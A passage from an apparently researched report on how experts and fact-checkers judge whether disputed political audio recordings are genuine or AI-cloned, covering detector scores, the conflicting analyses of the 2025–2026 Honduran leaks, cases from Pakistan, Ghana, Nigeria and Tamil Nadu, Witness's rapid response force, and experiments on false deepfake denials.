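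A detection tool's score of 72 per cent comes from a model trained to separate a particular collection of fakes from a particular collection of real recordings. If the developers have calibrated it well, about 72 per cent of the test files that received this score were fake. That rate applies only to files like those in the test, in the same proportions of real and fake. INTERPOL calls the percentages from current forensic tools probabilistic guesses rather than validated statistics, because nobody can see how the software reached them. Scores from different tools are not necessarily comparable, so averaging them can be misleading.

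An examiner can make the score useful by finding out how often the tool gives similar scores to known fakes and to known genuine recordings of the same kind. If 30 per cent of cloned Hausa phone calls score around 72, and so do 20 per cent of genuine ones, the result is only slight evidence of a fake. If only 1 per cent of genuine calls do, it is strong evidence. These figures are invented, and for most languages nobody has published real ones. Adebajo recommends a rough version of this check, trying the tool first on one known genuine file and one known fake. This can expose a useless tool, but two files are too few to establish an error rate.

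A tool that analyses overlapping four-second pieces of a recording and reports the highest score has about 300 chances to raise a false alarm in a ten-minute call. The user should ask which seconds produced the score, and whether a cough, a second voice or a burst of music might explain it.

A low score is hard to use as proof that a recording is genuine. A vice-presidential candidate in Ghana dismissed a video of his own public speech as a deepfake. The Force's experts confirmed that the video was authentic, but they found it hard to provide evidence, because showing that nobody manipulated a file is harder than pointing to a manipulation.

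Experts sometimes cannot tell whether a recording is real or fake. The Force got inconclusive results on recordings from Uganda, Venezuela and Nigeria because the sound was poor. The Nigerian recording came from a 2023 post by Peoples Gazette, the newspaper that published the Obi call.

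## The Honduran leaks of 2025 and 2026, where experts disagreed

Honduras had two large leaks of political recordings within seven months. Prosecutors vouched for the first set but do not appear to have published a test that outsiders could check. Several experts tested files from the second set and reached opposite conclusions about the same phone call.

### The recordings attributed to Cossette López

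The National Electoral Council, which runs elections in Honduras, has three councillors, one from each of the main parties. In October 2025, with a general election due on 30 November, Marlon Ochoa, the councillor from the governing party, Libre, gave prosecutors a set of recordings. He said one of the voices belonged to Cossette López, the councillor from the opposition National Party.

On 29 October the attorney general, Johel Zelaya, publicly presented the recordings. According to El Ciudadano's *Audio Recordings Linked to Electoral Advisor Shake Honduras*, they apparently capture López talking to Tomás Zambrano, the National Party's leader in Congress, and a military officer. Prosecutors alleged that the three were planning to sabotage the election. Zelaya declared "certainty" that the recordings were authentic. López said they were fabricated, and her party blamed AI.

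Libre lawmakers had put Zelaya in office, and the recordings, which came from Libre's own councillor, damaged a rival party a month before the vote. Even a correct finding from his office was therefore unlikely to convince the other side. The European Union's election observers criticised the prosecutors' conduct as partisan. That criticism does not support López's denial, because it did not address whether the voices were real.

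The day after the release, Progressive International, a network of left-wing organisations abroad that sympathised with Libre, expressed "grave concern" about the election in its statement *Red Alert* (2025), though it described the plot as alleged. Prosecutors later released three more recordings that they attributed to López.

The National Party's candidate, Nasry Asfura, narrowly won. No court appears to have ruled on López's denial that the recordings are genuine. In a study of the election, International IDEA (2026) found that public distrust of institutions had not caused an open crisis but was still unresolved. It recommended taking party politics out of electoral justice.

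### Thirty-seven files from an unnamed source

On 30 April 2026 the website Hondurasgate began publishing another set of recordings with Diario Red and Canal Red, two Spanish outlets founded by former deputy prime minister Pablo Iglesias. By 6 May they had released 37 files. MercoPress' *'Honduras Gate' audios linking Milei to a disinformation network stir controversy* (2026) describes them as private conversations on WhatsApp, Signal and Telegram between January and April 2026. Most were voice notes, and two were phone calls.

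The publishers attribute the main voice to Juan Orlando Hernández, president of Honduras from 2014 to 2022. A New York jury convicted him of drug trafficking in 2024, and President Trump pardoned him in December 2025. They attribute other voices to Asfura, by then president; his vice-president, María Antonieta Mejía; and Zambrano, by then president of Congress. The voice attributed to Hernández talks about raising money for a news site, run from the United States, that would attack left-wing governments in Mexico and Colombia and the family that leads Libre. It says Argentina's president, Javier Milei, is contributing 350,000 dollars.

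Hernández wrote on X that the recordings were false and the voice was not his. He also posted a video comparing one of the files with another recording of himself. Zambrano called the files a crude fabrication and accused the "international left" of spreading them, according to LatinAmerican Post. He added that some of the voices had Colombian or Nicaraguan accents. A phonetician could check that, but nobody outside the leak appears to have published a test of any file attributed to him. Milei's office neither confirmed nor denied the payment. Asfura stayed silent, according to *Hondurasgate* in the newsletter thefourthturningpoint.

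The publishers have not revealed their source, which is understandable if the person is in danger. But this means the chain of custody starts with the publishers, and nobody else can say what happened to the files before that. MercoPress found no record of any transfer of money, and Iglesias conceded to Perfil, an Argentine newspaper, that only the recordings support the story.

### The publishers' own test

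The publishers say they tested every file with Voice Inspector, a program made by the Czech company Phonexia. Reactionary International, a project that tracks far-right networks and defends the leak, describes a nine-step procedure. A file counted as authentic human speech if the probability of AI synthesis was below 10 per cent and the confidence was above 80 per cent.

Phonexia denied this in a statement on its website, saying that its software "was not used" in connection with the material, that it had no relationship with the publishers, and that their report contained numerous technical errors. It demanded that they remove its name. But the publishers, Hondurasgate, told the American news site Drop Site News that they had used Phonexia's tools through ordinary commercial access, without a formal partnership (Drop Site News, *Hondurasgate*).

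Both sides therefore agree that there was no partnership but contradict each other about whether anyone ran the software. MercoPress instead reported that Phonexia said the recording contained a human voice, without certifying whose. Nothing in Phonexia's statement supports this, and it sounds more like the publishers' result.

Phonexia's product brochure gives another reason for doubt. It describes Voice Inspector as a tool for comparing speakers and lists its results as likelihood ratios, which express how much better the evidence fits one speaker than another. It does not list a probability that AI made the file. The company may have added such a feature, but by Drop Site's account the publishers' analysis did not identify the speakers, though that is the program's main purpose. A licence record and the program's raw output would help to show who is right.

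Even if the publishers did run the software, a result of "human speech" would not rule out an impersonator, or real sentences cut and rearranged.

### The outside analyses

Three outside analyses followed, and none covered more than three files.

The first came from Graudio Forensics, an audio laboratory in Madrid. Its client, Beatriz Parra Cruz, sent two YouTube links on 6 May, and the laboratory signed its report, *Informe pericial de Autenticidad e Integridad de audio* (2026), on 18 May. The report does not explain her interest in the case. One file is a voice message in which Hernández supposedly talks about money for his pardon and announces that he will run for office. The other is a phone call in which he supposedly asks Asfura for money.

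Drop Site then commissioned Earshot, a non-profit that investigates sound recordings, to examine two files attributed to Hernández and one attributed to Asfura. It asked Earshot whether AI had generated the recordings and whether the voices matched the supposed speakers.

The third analysis began with a referral from Criterio.hn, a Honduran news site. Two teams of detection specialists, Deep Media and Cauth AI, examined three files attributed to Hernández: the call to Asfura, a recording about ruling Honduras by force, and another about getting churches to blame the left for the past. Criterio.hn's *Hondurasgate* (2026), dated 26 May, includes their findings.

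| | Client | Files | Copy used | Method | Finding | Stated limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publishers | Themselves | All 37 | Their own files | Phonexia software, which Phonexia disputes | Human speech | Speakers not identified |
| Graudio Forensics | Beatriz Parra Cruz | 2 | MP3s made from YouTube videos | Listening, spectrograms, tests for edits, AI detector | Synthetic speech: 76% for the voice message, 72% for the call to Asfura | No conclusive answer without the original files and recording device |
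| Earshot | Drop Site News | 3 | Not specified | Listening for breaths, hesitations and room noise; voice-comparison software | All three probably genuine | Phone-quality sound, so only moderate confidence |
| Deep Media | Case referred by Criterio.hn | 3 | Website files, joined together and converted to MP3 | Several detectors, then human review | Call to Asfura probably real, the force recording possibly manipulated, little evidence of AI in the churches one | Not conclusive; phone-like sound can hide a fake |
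| Cauth AI | Case referred by Criterio.hn | 3 | Website files in the Opus format | Several detectors; nobody listened | Call to Asfura real, the other two possibly manipulated | Some detectors may not have been trained on phone audio |

The outside analyses cover at most seven different files. For the other 30, the only published test is the one Phonexia disowns.

Criterio.hn's document resembles the work of Witness's Deepfakes Rapid Response Force, which also passes cases from journalists to several teams of specialists. But the document does not name any organisation that brought the teams together, so a connection with Witness is unconfirmed.

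### One call, two answers

The call in which Hernández supposedly asks Asfura for money is the only file known to appear in more than one outside analysis. Graudio's detector put the probability of synthetic speech at 72 per cent, which the laboratory called high. Deep Media judged the call probably real, and Cauth AI reported that every detector its team ran classified the call as real.

Differences between the copies may explain much of this conflict. Graudio used an online converter to save the sound of a YouTube video as an MP3. The recording had therefore been processed by the phone or app, the publishers' video, YouTube's compression and the converter before the laboratory opened it. The teams in the Criterio.hn case downloaded the call from the Hondurasgate site, where the publishers had posted the files in their original formats, according to Drop Site. Cauth AI analysed the files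 in Opus, the compression format WhatsApp uses for voice notes. Deep Media converted its files to MP3 and so lost some of the advantage of having the original formats.

Several of the signs of processing that Graudio reported have ordinary explanations. It found traces of AAC, a compression format that YouTube uses. It found no signal around 4,000 or 12,000 hertz, but a traditional phone line carries almost nothing above about 3,400 hertz. The laboratory acknowledged that a change of format could account for the missing frequencies.

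Most of Graudio's tests found no sign of editing in this call. The sound was continuous, with no stretches of digital silence or abrupt shifts in the waveform. The laboratory did list six brief sounds it considered abnormal, the last at 1 minute 36 seconds. Deep Media's detectors produced one significant spike, at about 1 minute 56 seconds. Unless the two copies start at different points, the analyses flagged different moments, which makes the case for an inserted sentence weaker than if they had matched.

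They also disagree about the speech itself. Graudio heard none of the hesitation or changes of pace normal in phone calls, and noted that the call has no greeting or goodbye. Cauth AI found the voice and intonation natural, but relied only on software reports. Deep Media's reviewers included a native Spanish speaker. A leaker could easily have trimmed the greeting, so its absence is weak evidence, but the flat delivery would deserve attention if other listeners heard it too.

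Graudio's detector was trained on both phone and studio-quality speech, which suits this recording. But the laboratory gave no false alarm rate for phone calls copied from YouTube, so it is unclear how much weight the 72 per cent score deserves. The score also varied from one half-second to the next, and the tool's results on which cloning program might have made the voice were confusing.

The Criterio.hn document also has problems. In its first summary, Deep Media found signs of manipulation in all three files, including the call to Asfura. After the team gave more detail on each recording, an update moved its assessment much closer to Cauth AI's. The overall label remained "Possibly Gen AI", above a paragraph calling the first file "probably real". A note on limitations says that the human and machine reviews differed slightly, then describes both as leaning against manipulation. The two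 teams' agreement therefore does not amount to two firm, independent verdicts.

The evidence that AI made this call is weaker than the evidence that it did not, because the teams that cleared it had a better copy and the other signs Graudio cited are easy to explain. But Hernández denied that the voice is his, and none of these three analyses reports comparing it with known recordings of him. A human impersonator therefore remains possible, and his denial of this call is unresolved.

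### What Earshot's result adds

Earshot does not appear to have tested the disputed call. Drop Site describes one file in which Hernández tells Asfura that he owes him the presidency, and another in which Asfura discusses an American airbase on the island of Roatán. In the third, Hernández tells Mejía that he has the $350,000 from Milei and needs another $300,000 to open a media office in the United States. This file is easy to confuse with the disputed call because both are about money.

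Earshot is the only outside examiner known to have compared the voices with recordings of the supposed speakers. It used the program Resemblyzer and found that they matched. A cloned voice could also match, so the finding that AI was probably not involved depends mostly on the breaths, hesitations and background noise, which forgers can now add.

Graudio's stronger result, the 76 per cent, was for the voice message about the pardon. It found 64 points where the signal dropped out completely, 15 abnormal sounds, and breathing that did not fit continuous natural speech, and concluded that someone had intentionally manipulated the file. Two of the gaps it illustrates last about 0.07 and 0.01 seconds, and an app can cause gaps that short without any editing. The breathing is harder to explain that way. No other laboratory is known to have examined this file.

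Cauth AI relied on a similar clue when it suspected the recording about ruling by force. The silences in that recording were about 250 times quieter than those in the call to Asfura, which could mean that cloning software had produced them. It could also mean that one file was a voice note and the other a phone call, which are processed differently. Cauth AI also noticed a change in the speaker, surroundings or device at 14 to 15 seconds. Deep Media's main spike came close to that, at 12 seconds, so an examiner with the original file should look at that passage first.

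### How each side used the results

Drop Site's headline reported Earshot's moderate confidence accurately, but the article later states that the leaked files "confirm" Trump's willingness to use psychological operations in Latin America. That treats three files that were probably genuine as proof of a wider plot. An opinion article on the American site Common Dreams was more careful, saying that the publishers' claims of verification now seemed "at least partially substantiated". That was fair for the three files Earshot tested, but Earshot's finding does not validate the disputed Phonexia analysis or show that the other 34 files are genuine.

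Politicians abroad reacted before any outside test could have settled whether the recordings were authentic. Mexico's president, Claudia Sheinbaum, said she had listened to some of them and found it striking that they appeared after Hernández's release, according to Latin Times. Colombia's president at the time, Gustavo Petro, treated the recordings as real. Both had been named as targets of the supposed campaign, which gave them reason to demand an investigation and to believe the recordings.

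Supporters of the Honduran government said that AI had made the recordings. Their best technical argument came from Graudio's report, a copy of which was on the Honduran site Extra Digital. The report gives figures of 72 and 76 per cent, but it also warns, in capital letters, that the laboratory could not reach an unequivocal conclusion without the originals.

The disputed Phonexia test also appears in a criminal complaint asking for Hernández's immediate extradition to Honduras. Criterio.hn's *Denuncia Contra Juan Orlando Hernandez* (2026), which is the text of that complaint, says that expert voice analysis with Phonexia's software has corroborated the recordings, and cites "independent" press reports. Those reports repeated the publishers' claim, so they were not independent confirmation. Criterio.hn's own referral had produced a document recording that Phonexia denied any part in the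 verification. Prosecutors could still investigate the complaint, but they would need evidence from phones, bank records or witnesses.

### No official answer since June

By mid-June 2026 Congress had announced that it would send the recordings to laboratories in the United States. A foreign laboratory might have the skill and independence that Honduran bodies lack. But the president of Congress is Zambrano, whose voice is supposedly on some of the files, and he had already called them fabrications. If Congress chooses the laboratory, selects the files and receives the report, opponents will have much the same complaint that the National Party had about Zelaya in 2025. No result appears to have been published.

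On 28 July, El Ciudadano's *Hondurasgate* (2026) presented a further leak as exposing a plan by Asfura's government for mass digital surveillance, following guidance from Israeli operators.

That summer, Honduran prosecutors took a fraud and money-laundering case against Hernández to the Supreme Court, but the authenticity of the leaked recordings was not at issue. They presented 19 pieces of evidence about the alleged diversion of 62 million lempiras in public money, as Pavón (2026) reported on 13 August in *Fiscalía presenta 19 pruebas contra Juan Orlando Hernández por presunto desvío*. Gabriela Castellanos, the head of the National Anti-Corruption Council, a civil society watchdog, thought the prosecutors had failed in their case against him, according to Dubón (2026), in *CNA considera que Ministerio Público fracasó en el caso contra Juan Orlando*. Her criticism makes it harder to expect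 the same office to settle a dispute over his voice to everyone's satisfaction.

Some outlets no longer mention the dispute. On 26 October 2026, YAC News' *Leak ties Trump-pardoned narco ex-president to US destabilisation plot against Mexico* reported as fact that Hernández "was recorded" discussing the plot 60 days after his pardon. That would be about 30 January, the date the publishers give for the call that Graudio and the two teams disagreed about.

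## How fact-checkers work without a laboratory of their own

Few disputed recordings get as much expert attention as the Honduran call. More often, a reporter with a laptop and some free software has to decide on deadline what to publish while the recording is still spreading.

### From a tip to a verdict

On 10 August 2026 the Instagram page Pakistan Connect posted a recording of a heated exchange, supposedly from a WhatsApp group of the Pakistani party PTI. A voice attributed to Senator Mashal Yousafzai accuses the party's secretary general, Salman Akram Raja, of taking money in connection with Pakistan Bar Council elections. A voice attributed to Raja replies that his life is an "open book". Soch Fact Check (2026), a Pakistani fact-checking organisation, published a step-by-step account of its investigation into the recording.

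Newsrooms find suspect clips by monitoring social media and asking the public for tips. GIJN's *How to Identify and Investigate AI Audio Deepfakes* recommends a dedicated WhatsApp number, and describes a Brazilian project in which 24 media organisations published the same number and shared the tips they received. Checking a clip that few people have heard may give it a bigger audience, so editors first look at how fast it is spreading and who is sharing it.

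Fact-checkers next look for the earliest copy. Soch Fact Check looked at reports by several Pakistani news organisations and found that none had the original file, its metadata or a chain of custody. Most only called the recording "alleged". A similar search succeeded in Bolivia, where a vice-minister, Hernán Paredes, presented a recording of Evo Morales as new at a press conference on 8 May 2026. Bolivia Verifica matched its words and sounds to a genuine recording, public since June 2025, and found that someone had cut and rearranged the passages, according to Ground News' *Government Presents as Recent an Audio by Evo Morales* (2026). A detector would probably have found no AI, because the voice was real.

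Reporters also ask the people on the recording whether it is genuine. Neither Raja nor Yousafzai replied to Soch Fact Check, so there is no denial to assess. Other checks need little equipment. When a crude imitation of Joe Biden circulated in 2023, the Ukrainian organisation StopFake played it to native speakers of American English, who noticed at once that the voice mispronounced "patriot".

Soch Fact Check then tried detectors. Six models on DeepFake-O-Meter, a platform run by the University at Buffalo in the United States, gave scores from 79.1 to 100 per cent for AI. A commercial tool, Hive Moderation, gave 61.5 per cent for one moment nine seconds in. Some tools are not free, or are too narrow to help. In 2024 one voice detector that GIJN listed cost almost 20 dollars a month with no trial, and another could recognise only speech made with its own company's software. By contrast, the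 man who cloned Biden's voice for a robocall that year told NBC News the job took under 20 minutes and cost a dollar.

Finally, Soch Fact Check sent the recording to GODDS, a service at Northwestern University near Chicago that combines software with human analysts. Of its 70 detection models, 45 rated the whole recording as probably fake. Sixty-three rated the first half as probably fake, but only 39, just over half, did so for the second. The two analysts thought that someone had joined two separate recordings, because the second half had background noise and the first had none. They concluded that the recording was probably AI-generated.

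The join is weaker evidence than it seems. People arguing in a WhatsApp group often use voice notes, so a genuine argument could also consist of separate recordings made in different rooms. The models' agreement on the first half is more persuasive, though the 70 models' results are not fully independent of one another. Soch Fact Check's verdict was "likely fake", which is about as strong a conclusion as the evidence supports. It also noted that the GODDS analysis had not established whether the whole recording was synthetic, and that the allegations against Raja remained unverified.

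### The Deepfakes Rapid Response Force

Witness launched its Deepfakes Rapid Response Force in March 2023 to connect journalists and fact-checkers with forensic experts, according to its *Deepfake Rapid Response Force* page. Newsrooms apply through an online form. Anlen, who managed the project, told GIJN that it mostly worked with fact-checkers and local journalists who had few tools, and was less likely to take requests from The New York Times or The Guardian, which have their own resources. The pilot had about 40 experts in 15 teams, some specializing in audio, video or images and others with local knowledge. The force takes some of the most difficult cases, and its members use their independent judgement, according to its *Expression of interest* form.

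Witness does not appear to have published a rule for assigning cases, but several teams usually work on the same file. Three teams examined the Tamil Nadu clips in 2023, and four examined a Ghanaian video in 2024. Witness explains the findings and the limits of the tools in plain language and passes them to the journalists, who "can do whatever they wish with that data", Anlen said. If the teams disagree, the newsroom has to decide how to report it.

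The Force can take only a small number of cases. In the pilot, the experts looked at dozens of suspicious clips and investigated six in depth, four of which were audio. Witness's *Overview of TRIED* (the benchmark for detection tools) gives percentages for the first two years but not the total number of cases. Audio made up 64 per cent of cases, and 30 per cent came from Africa, slightly more than from Asia or Europe. In 36 per cent of cases, even some of the most advanced detectors gave no reliable result. In a third of cases, the experts turned to other methods, such as studying metadata or tracking the accounts that shared the file.

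Agunwa and Cobbinah (2025), a Witness manager and a Ghanaian news editor, report that in a third of the Force's 2024 cases, politicians falsely called authentic material AI-generated. Witness (2026) gives a similar share for all the Force's cases, but also counts false claims by confused members of the public. Neither figure measures how common false denials are in general, because journalists send the Force the cases they cannot solve themselves.

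The cases from 2025 revealed new ways for detectors to fail. Wojciak and Anlen describe a video used as evidence against protesters in Georgia. A detector flagged it as AI, but experts found only ordinary editing: blurred areas and a red circle highlighting a detail. Many detectors look for faces, so they are of little use on footage of an explosion or a fire. People are also less willing to accept a verdict without an explanation. Fact-checkers asked for a full analysis of a video of Burkina Faso's leader, Ibrahim Traoré, even though it showed clear signs of manipulation, because they needed something to show their readers.

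Wojciak and Anlen's main lesson is that human experts have to interpret what the tools produce, but this doesn't always happen. When a human rights group sent in extremely graphic footage, some of the experts chose not to watch it and relied on software. Several tools agreed, but if they had conflicted, there might have been nobody to resolve the disagreement.

### Two clips from Tamil Nadu

The Force's best-documented case involves Palanivel Thiaga Rajan, who was finance minister of the Indian state of Tamil Nadu in April 2023. K. Annamalai, state leader of the BJP, which was in opposition there, released two recordings. In the first, a noisy 26-second clip, a voice accuses members of the minister's party, the DMK, of illegally amassing $3.6 billion. In the second, a much clearer 56-second clip released on 25 April, the voice criticises the DMK and praises the BJP.

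Thiaga Rajan called the first clip "fabricated" and "machine-generated", and published an analysis of its distortions. He told people never to trust audio without an attributable source, and cited news about AI songs that imitated Drake and The Weeknd. He blamed the second clip on a "blackmail gang" that wanted to divide his party, and said nobody had claimed to be the source of either recording. In another statement he accused the BJP of releasing "fabricated audios".

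The news site Rest of World asked the Force to test both clips. Its article *An Indian politician says scandalous audio clips are AI deepfakes* (2023) reports what each team found.

| Team | First clip (26 seconds) | Second clip (56 seconds) |
|---|---|---|
| Deep Media, a detection company | Inconclusive: the voice might be AI, but there was too much noise to tell | Authentic, with 87% confidence from its detector |
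| University of Naples Federico II | Matched his voice at first, then moved away from it, possibly because of noise | Authentic throughout |
| Reality Defender, a detection company | "Very likely fake" | Likely authentic |

The second clip is therefore very probably genuine, and his claim that it was fabricated is very probably false. It is still unclear whether the first clip is genuine. The Naples team compared both clips with 50 minutes of clean audio from three of his speeches, so its result for the second clip is evidence that the voice was both human and his. Reality Defender suspected the first clip because some words seemed to drop out, as if voice-conversion software had failed to pronounce them. It added that a forger might have dropped the words on purpose to make the clip seem authentic.

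One argument that the second clip was authentic came from Deep Media's chief executive, Rijul Gupta, who said that the software available at the time would struggle to produce English with that southern Indian accent at that quality. This was reasonable in 2023, but an examiner could not rely on it now.

A newsroom that gave one verdict on both clips would have been wrong about at least one or too vague about both. Thiaga Rajan's technical objections concerned the noisier clip, where they were hardest to refute, but many people would have taken them as an answer to both. Rest of World published the results only after the chief minister had moved him from finance to information technology in May 2023, though that does not prove that the clips were the reason.

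### Ghana, 2024

Before Ghana's election in December 2024, fact-checkers dealt with both a genuine video dismissed as fake and fake recordings passed off as leaks. The video showed Matthew Opoku Prempeh, the governing party's candidate for vice-president, promising small-scale miners that the government would return the excavators it had seized. The promise was politically damaging because illegal mining destroys Ghana's forests and rivers, and his campaign quickly called the video doctored.

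The broadcaster GHOne noticed a sign-language interpreter beside the speaker on stage and asked two independent interpreters what the signs meant, but their answers differed. Journalists then compared several videos of the speech from different angles and found the same words in each. Agunwa and Cobbinah write that all four of the Force's teams found no evidence of AI manipulation. The teams relied mainly on the matching angles, the crowd and the interpreter, and two also ran detectors. The campaign, whose denial was false, did not respond to the findings.

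The fake recording of Vice-President Bawumia was harder to examine because there were no other angles to compare it with. In it, a voice calls Ghanaians "very gullible and weak-minded" and tells colleagues to keep promising them "a lot of goody". Fact-Check Ghana called the clip AI-generated on 5 December, two days after it appeared, and GhanaFact called it "likely to be inauthentic" on 6 December, the day before the vote. The American fact-checking site PolitiFact rated it "False" only after the vote.

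Dubawa, which also checked the clip, tried three detectors, including Hive Moderation, but their results were too inconsistent to rely on. Its staff instead compared the speech patterns and intonation with Bawumia's earlier interviews. PolitiFact likewise relied on the mismatch between the voice and his public speeches. These comparisons are decent evidence against the recording because hours of Bawumia's speech are available online, but they support GhanaFact's "likely" better than a verdict of "False".

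The Ghanaian organisations were quick partly because they had prepared together. *Countering electoral disinformation* (Asante, 2025) describes how a coalition of fact-checkers ran two situation rooms from 4 to 11 December. The coalition found about three fake "secret recordings" of the two main candidates. In one, Bawumia's opponent, John Mahama, seemed to plan election rigging with an electoral officer. Research ICT Africa's *Exploring the role of coalitions in mitigating disinformation during Ghana’s 2024 elections* concludes that disinformation did not significantly undermine the election's outcome.

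Partisans also copied the fact-checkers' methods. Ghanaian media post branded graphics called news cards online, and newsrooms had been stamping "FAKE NEWS" on forged ones. Party supporters began putting the same stamp on any card that embarrassed their side, true or not. GHOne responded by attaching recordings of politicians' actual words to its cards, with a "SOUND ON" label. The recordings make a quotation harder to dispute, but only if the audience believes the audio is real.

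### Nigeria, 2023

After Nigeria's 2023 election, fact-checkers had much less success with the call between Peter Obi and Bishop Oyedepo. Chioma Iruke, of the Centre for Democracy and Development, told Dubawa that no tool could properly test it. Her alternative was to listen to a lot of the person's speech, including how they talk when tense, and compare it with the recording. This can take a week, and sometimes months.

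Elizabeth Ogunbamowo, a fact-checker at Dubawa, dropped some audio claims from that election because she could not be sure whether they were true. She was uneasy that other journalists had published verdicts on audio after using a tool meant for video. Deepware, which The ICIR's reporter tried on the Obi call, is mainly a video scanner.

Dubawa's article says fact-checkers debunked both the Obi call and the Atiku recording, but that this "did little to change the minds" of voters who had accepted them. The complaint is fair for the Atiku recording, which the think tank had found to be edited together. It is less fair for the Obi call, where PRNigeria's check found no evidence of a deepfake. A voter who still thought that call was real was not necessarily ignoring the evidence.

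Silas Jonathan, who manages digital investigations at a Nigerian research centre linked to Dubawa's parent organisation, said political, religious and regional divisions lead people to believe what suits them, and sometimes to question a finding even after someone has verified it. He and his colleagues know their audience well, but nobody appears to have measured voters' opinions before and after the checks.

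### Bias, platforms and money

In Sudan, the fact-checking organisation Beam Reports has faced the same distrust during a war. In interviews from August 2025 that Mohamed cites, Beam Reports and the researcher Mohamed Suliman both described frequent accusations of bias. Beam Reports attributed some of them to readers who reject any check that contradicts their politics. Suliman accepted that individual fact-checkers can be biased too. Both found X less cooperative than Meta and YouTube, and said corrections reach far fewer people than the original falsehoods. Beam Reports also finds it hard to correct people's memory of something they have seen. Mohamed concludes that such organisations need detectors that understand Sudanese dialect, and that they should publish through radio, television and community meetings as well as online.

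Fact-checkers elsewhere report similar problems. The International Fact-Checking Network's *State of the Fact-Checkers Report 2025* (2026) covers 141 organisations in 71 countries. Half called deepfakes and other synthetic media a major challenge, and another 42 per cent called them a moderate one. More than a third complained of poor support for languages other than English, though that question covered all AI tools, including those for translation and research. In 2025 about 29 per cent faced pressure, restrictions or interference from a government, and 20 per cent faced legal action over their journalism.

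Money was the most common worry. Revenue fell at 45 per cent of the organisations, 38 per cent cut staff, and 76 per cent described their finances as vulnerable or in crisis. Most have ten or fewer full-time employees. In January 2025 Meta, which owns Facebook and WhatsApp, announced that it would end its programme of paying fact-checkers in the United States. It had not ended the programme elsewhere, and Duke Reporters' Lab's *2025 census* (2025) counted nearly 160 participating projects, about a third of the fact-checking projects active worldwide. Meta's share of the surveyed organisations' revenue fell from an average of 45.5 per cent in 2024 to 34.3 per cent in 2025. TikTok's share more than halved, and the end of the American aid agency USAID cut media funding in Africa, Asia, Latin America and Eastern Europe.

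A newsroom that lost Meta's programme would lose both money and a way to reach readers. Beam Reports, the only Sudanese organisation in the programme, can get a "False" label and a correction attached to a post on Meta's platforms. Without the programme, people would have to find its checks themselves. Depending on Meta is also awkward, because 78 per cent of the organisations in the survey named its platforms among the most common sources of the falsehoods they check.

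The number of active fact-checking outlets has fallen only slightly. Jacobson (2026) reports in *At GlobalFact 2026, fact-checkers report challenges, resilience* that 30 closed in 2025 and ten opened, leaving 437 active by mid-2026, 27 below the 2024 peak. At the conference, Angie Drobnic Holan, director of the International Fact-Checking Network, said that politicians had accused its members of bias even when they had made every effort to be fair, and she invited the absent technology platforms to return. The losses may affect the checking of disputed audio more than the totals suggest, because a shrinking team could easily drop a recording that takes weeks to check, though the survey did not cover this.

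### Relying on a few experts abroad

The same specialists work on disputes in distant countries. Deep Media tested the Tamil Nadu clips in 2023 and, in 2026, the Honduran files that Criterio.hn referred to it. Soch Fact Check turned to two American universities for the Pakistani recording.

Foreign experts are less exposed to local political pressure, since a minister in Accra or Chennai cannot sack a professor in Naples, and they have no obvious side in a local election. But politicians can dismiss them as outsiders, and they may not know the local language. Some work for companies that sell detectors, which gives them a reason to show that their product can reach an answer. If newsrooms everywhere consult the same few teams, a weakness in those teams' tools will affect many disputes at once.

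The Force's other difficulty is limited capacity. An election produces many suspicious clips in the same few days, and the Force has to choose among requests from several continents. Its future also depends on one non-profit, which has had an interim director since October 2026, when Sam Gregory's departure was announced.

On 24 September 2026 Witness launched its first regional Force, in Brazil, ahead of the October election, according to its *Reality Check* news page. Brazilian forensic experts work alongside Brazilian fact-checkers, which should reduce the language problem and the wait. Brazil already had both kinds of specialist, but in Sudan Witness would have to train people and pay for tools before it could set up anything similar.

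### Publishing "inconclusive", or waiting

A newsroom whose experts cannot agree can publish that result or hold the story until better evidence arrives. The case for waiting is strongest just before a vote. An inconclusive check repeats the allegation, and it lets the politician say that experts could not confirm the recording and the leaker say that they could not disprove it. Ogunbamowo's decision to drop claims she could not settle also protected Dubawa's reputation, which it relies on when it does reach a conclusion.

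There is also a case for publishing inconclusive findings, because a firm answer may never come. The original file often stays with an anonymous leaker, and advanced detectors gave no reliable result in more than a third of the Force's cases. A newsroom that waited for certainty would say nothing about many of the recordings that worry people most, leaving them to amateurs like the anonymous account that declared the Obi call fake. If newsrooms published only conclusive results, readers would come to think that tests nearly always work, and a politician could then present an honest "we don't know" as a sign that something was wrong with the recording.

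Waiting makes sense while few people have heard a clip. Once broadcasters are discussing it or the politician has answered it, silence no longer limits its spread, and publishing is better. Fact-checkers then have to report more than "inconclusive". Rest of World told readers that three teams judged one clip authentic but disagreed about the other, and explained each team's reasoning in a way that non-experts could use. GIJN advises putting a verified statement by the candidate on the same subject near the top, so that people who read only the beginning learn something true.

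Someone also has to return to the story, because an original file or a witness may turn up after the election. An organisation with five employees and a falling budget may have nobody free to do it.

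## Whether the public believes the claim

Newsrooms rarely learn whether the public accepted a politician's denial. Election results, such as Jugnauth's defeat in Mauritius, are a poor guide because voters judge other things too. Researchers can isolate the effect of a denial in an experiment by showing everyone the same scandal and changing only what the politician says about it.

Denying that a recording is real can help a politician for different reasons. Some people believe the denial. Others don't trust the politician but have come to doubt all recordings, so even a genuine one doesn't convince them. Still others don't care whether the recording is genuine. Asking people only whether they support the politician doesn't distinguish these reactions, so the exact questions each study asked matter.

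### Five experiments in the United States

Schiff and colleagues surveyed 15,287 American adults in five experiments between February 2021 and November 2022. Each participant learned about a real scandal in which one of four former politicians, two Democrats and two Republicans, had said something offensive or embarrassing. In two experiments, some participants watched a short video of the remarks and others read a transcript. In the other three, everyone read text.

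The researchers then attributed a response to the politician. One false denial appealed to uncertainty. *Watch out for false claims of deepfakes, and actual deepfakes* (Schiff, Schiff and Bueno, 2024) quotes its key line, "you can't know what's true these days". Another blamed the politician's opponents. Denials of a video called it a deepfake, while denials of a written report called the story false and misleading. In four of the experiments, a control group saw no response. Participants then said whether they would support, defend, vote for or donate to the politician, and the researchers combined the answers into one score.

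The table shows how much each denial raised that score, compared with no response, in the two experiments that used both text and video. Effects are in standard deviations, a measure of how widely people's answers vary. Political psychologists usually consider an effect of 0.1 small and 0.2 medium-sized.

| False denial | Written report, 2021 | Written report, 2022 | Video, 2021 | Video, 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
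| Appeals to uncertainty | 0.19 | 0.24 | No significant effect | No significant effect |
| Blames opponents | 0.15 | 0.21 | No significant effect | 0.14 |

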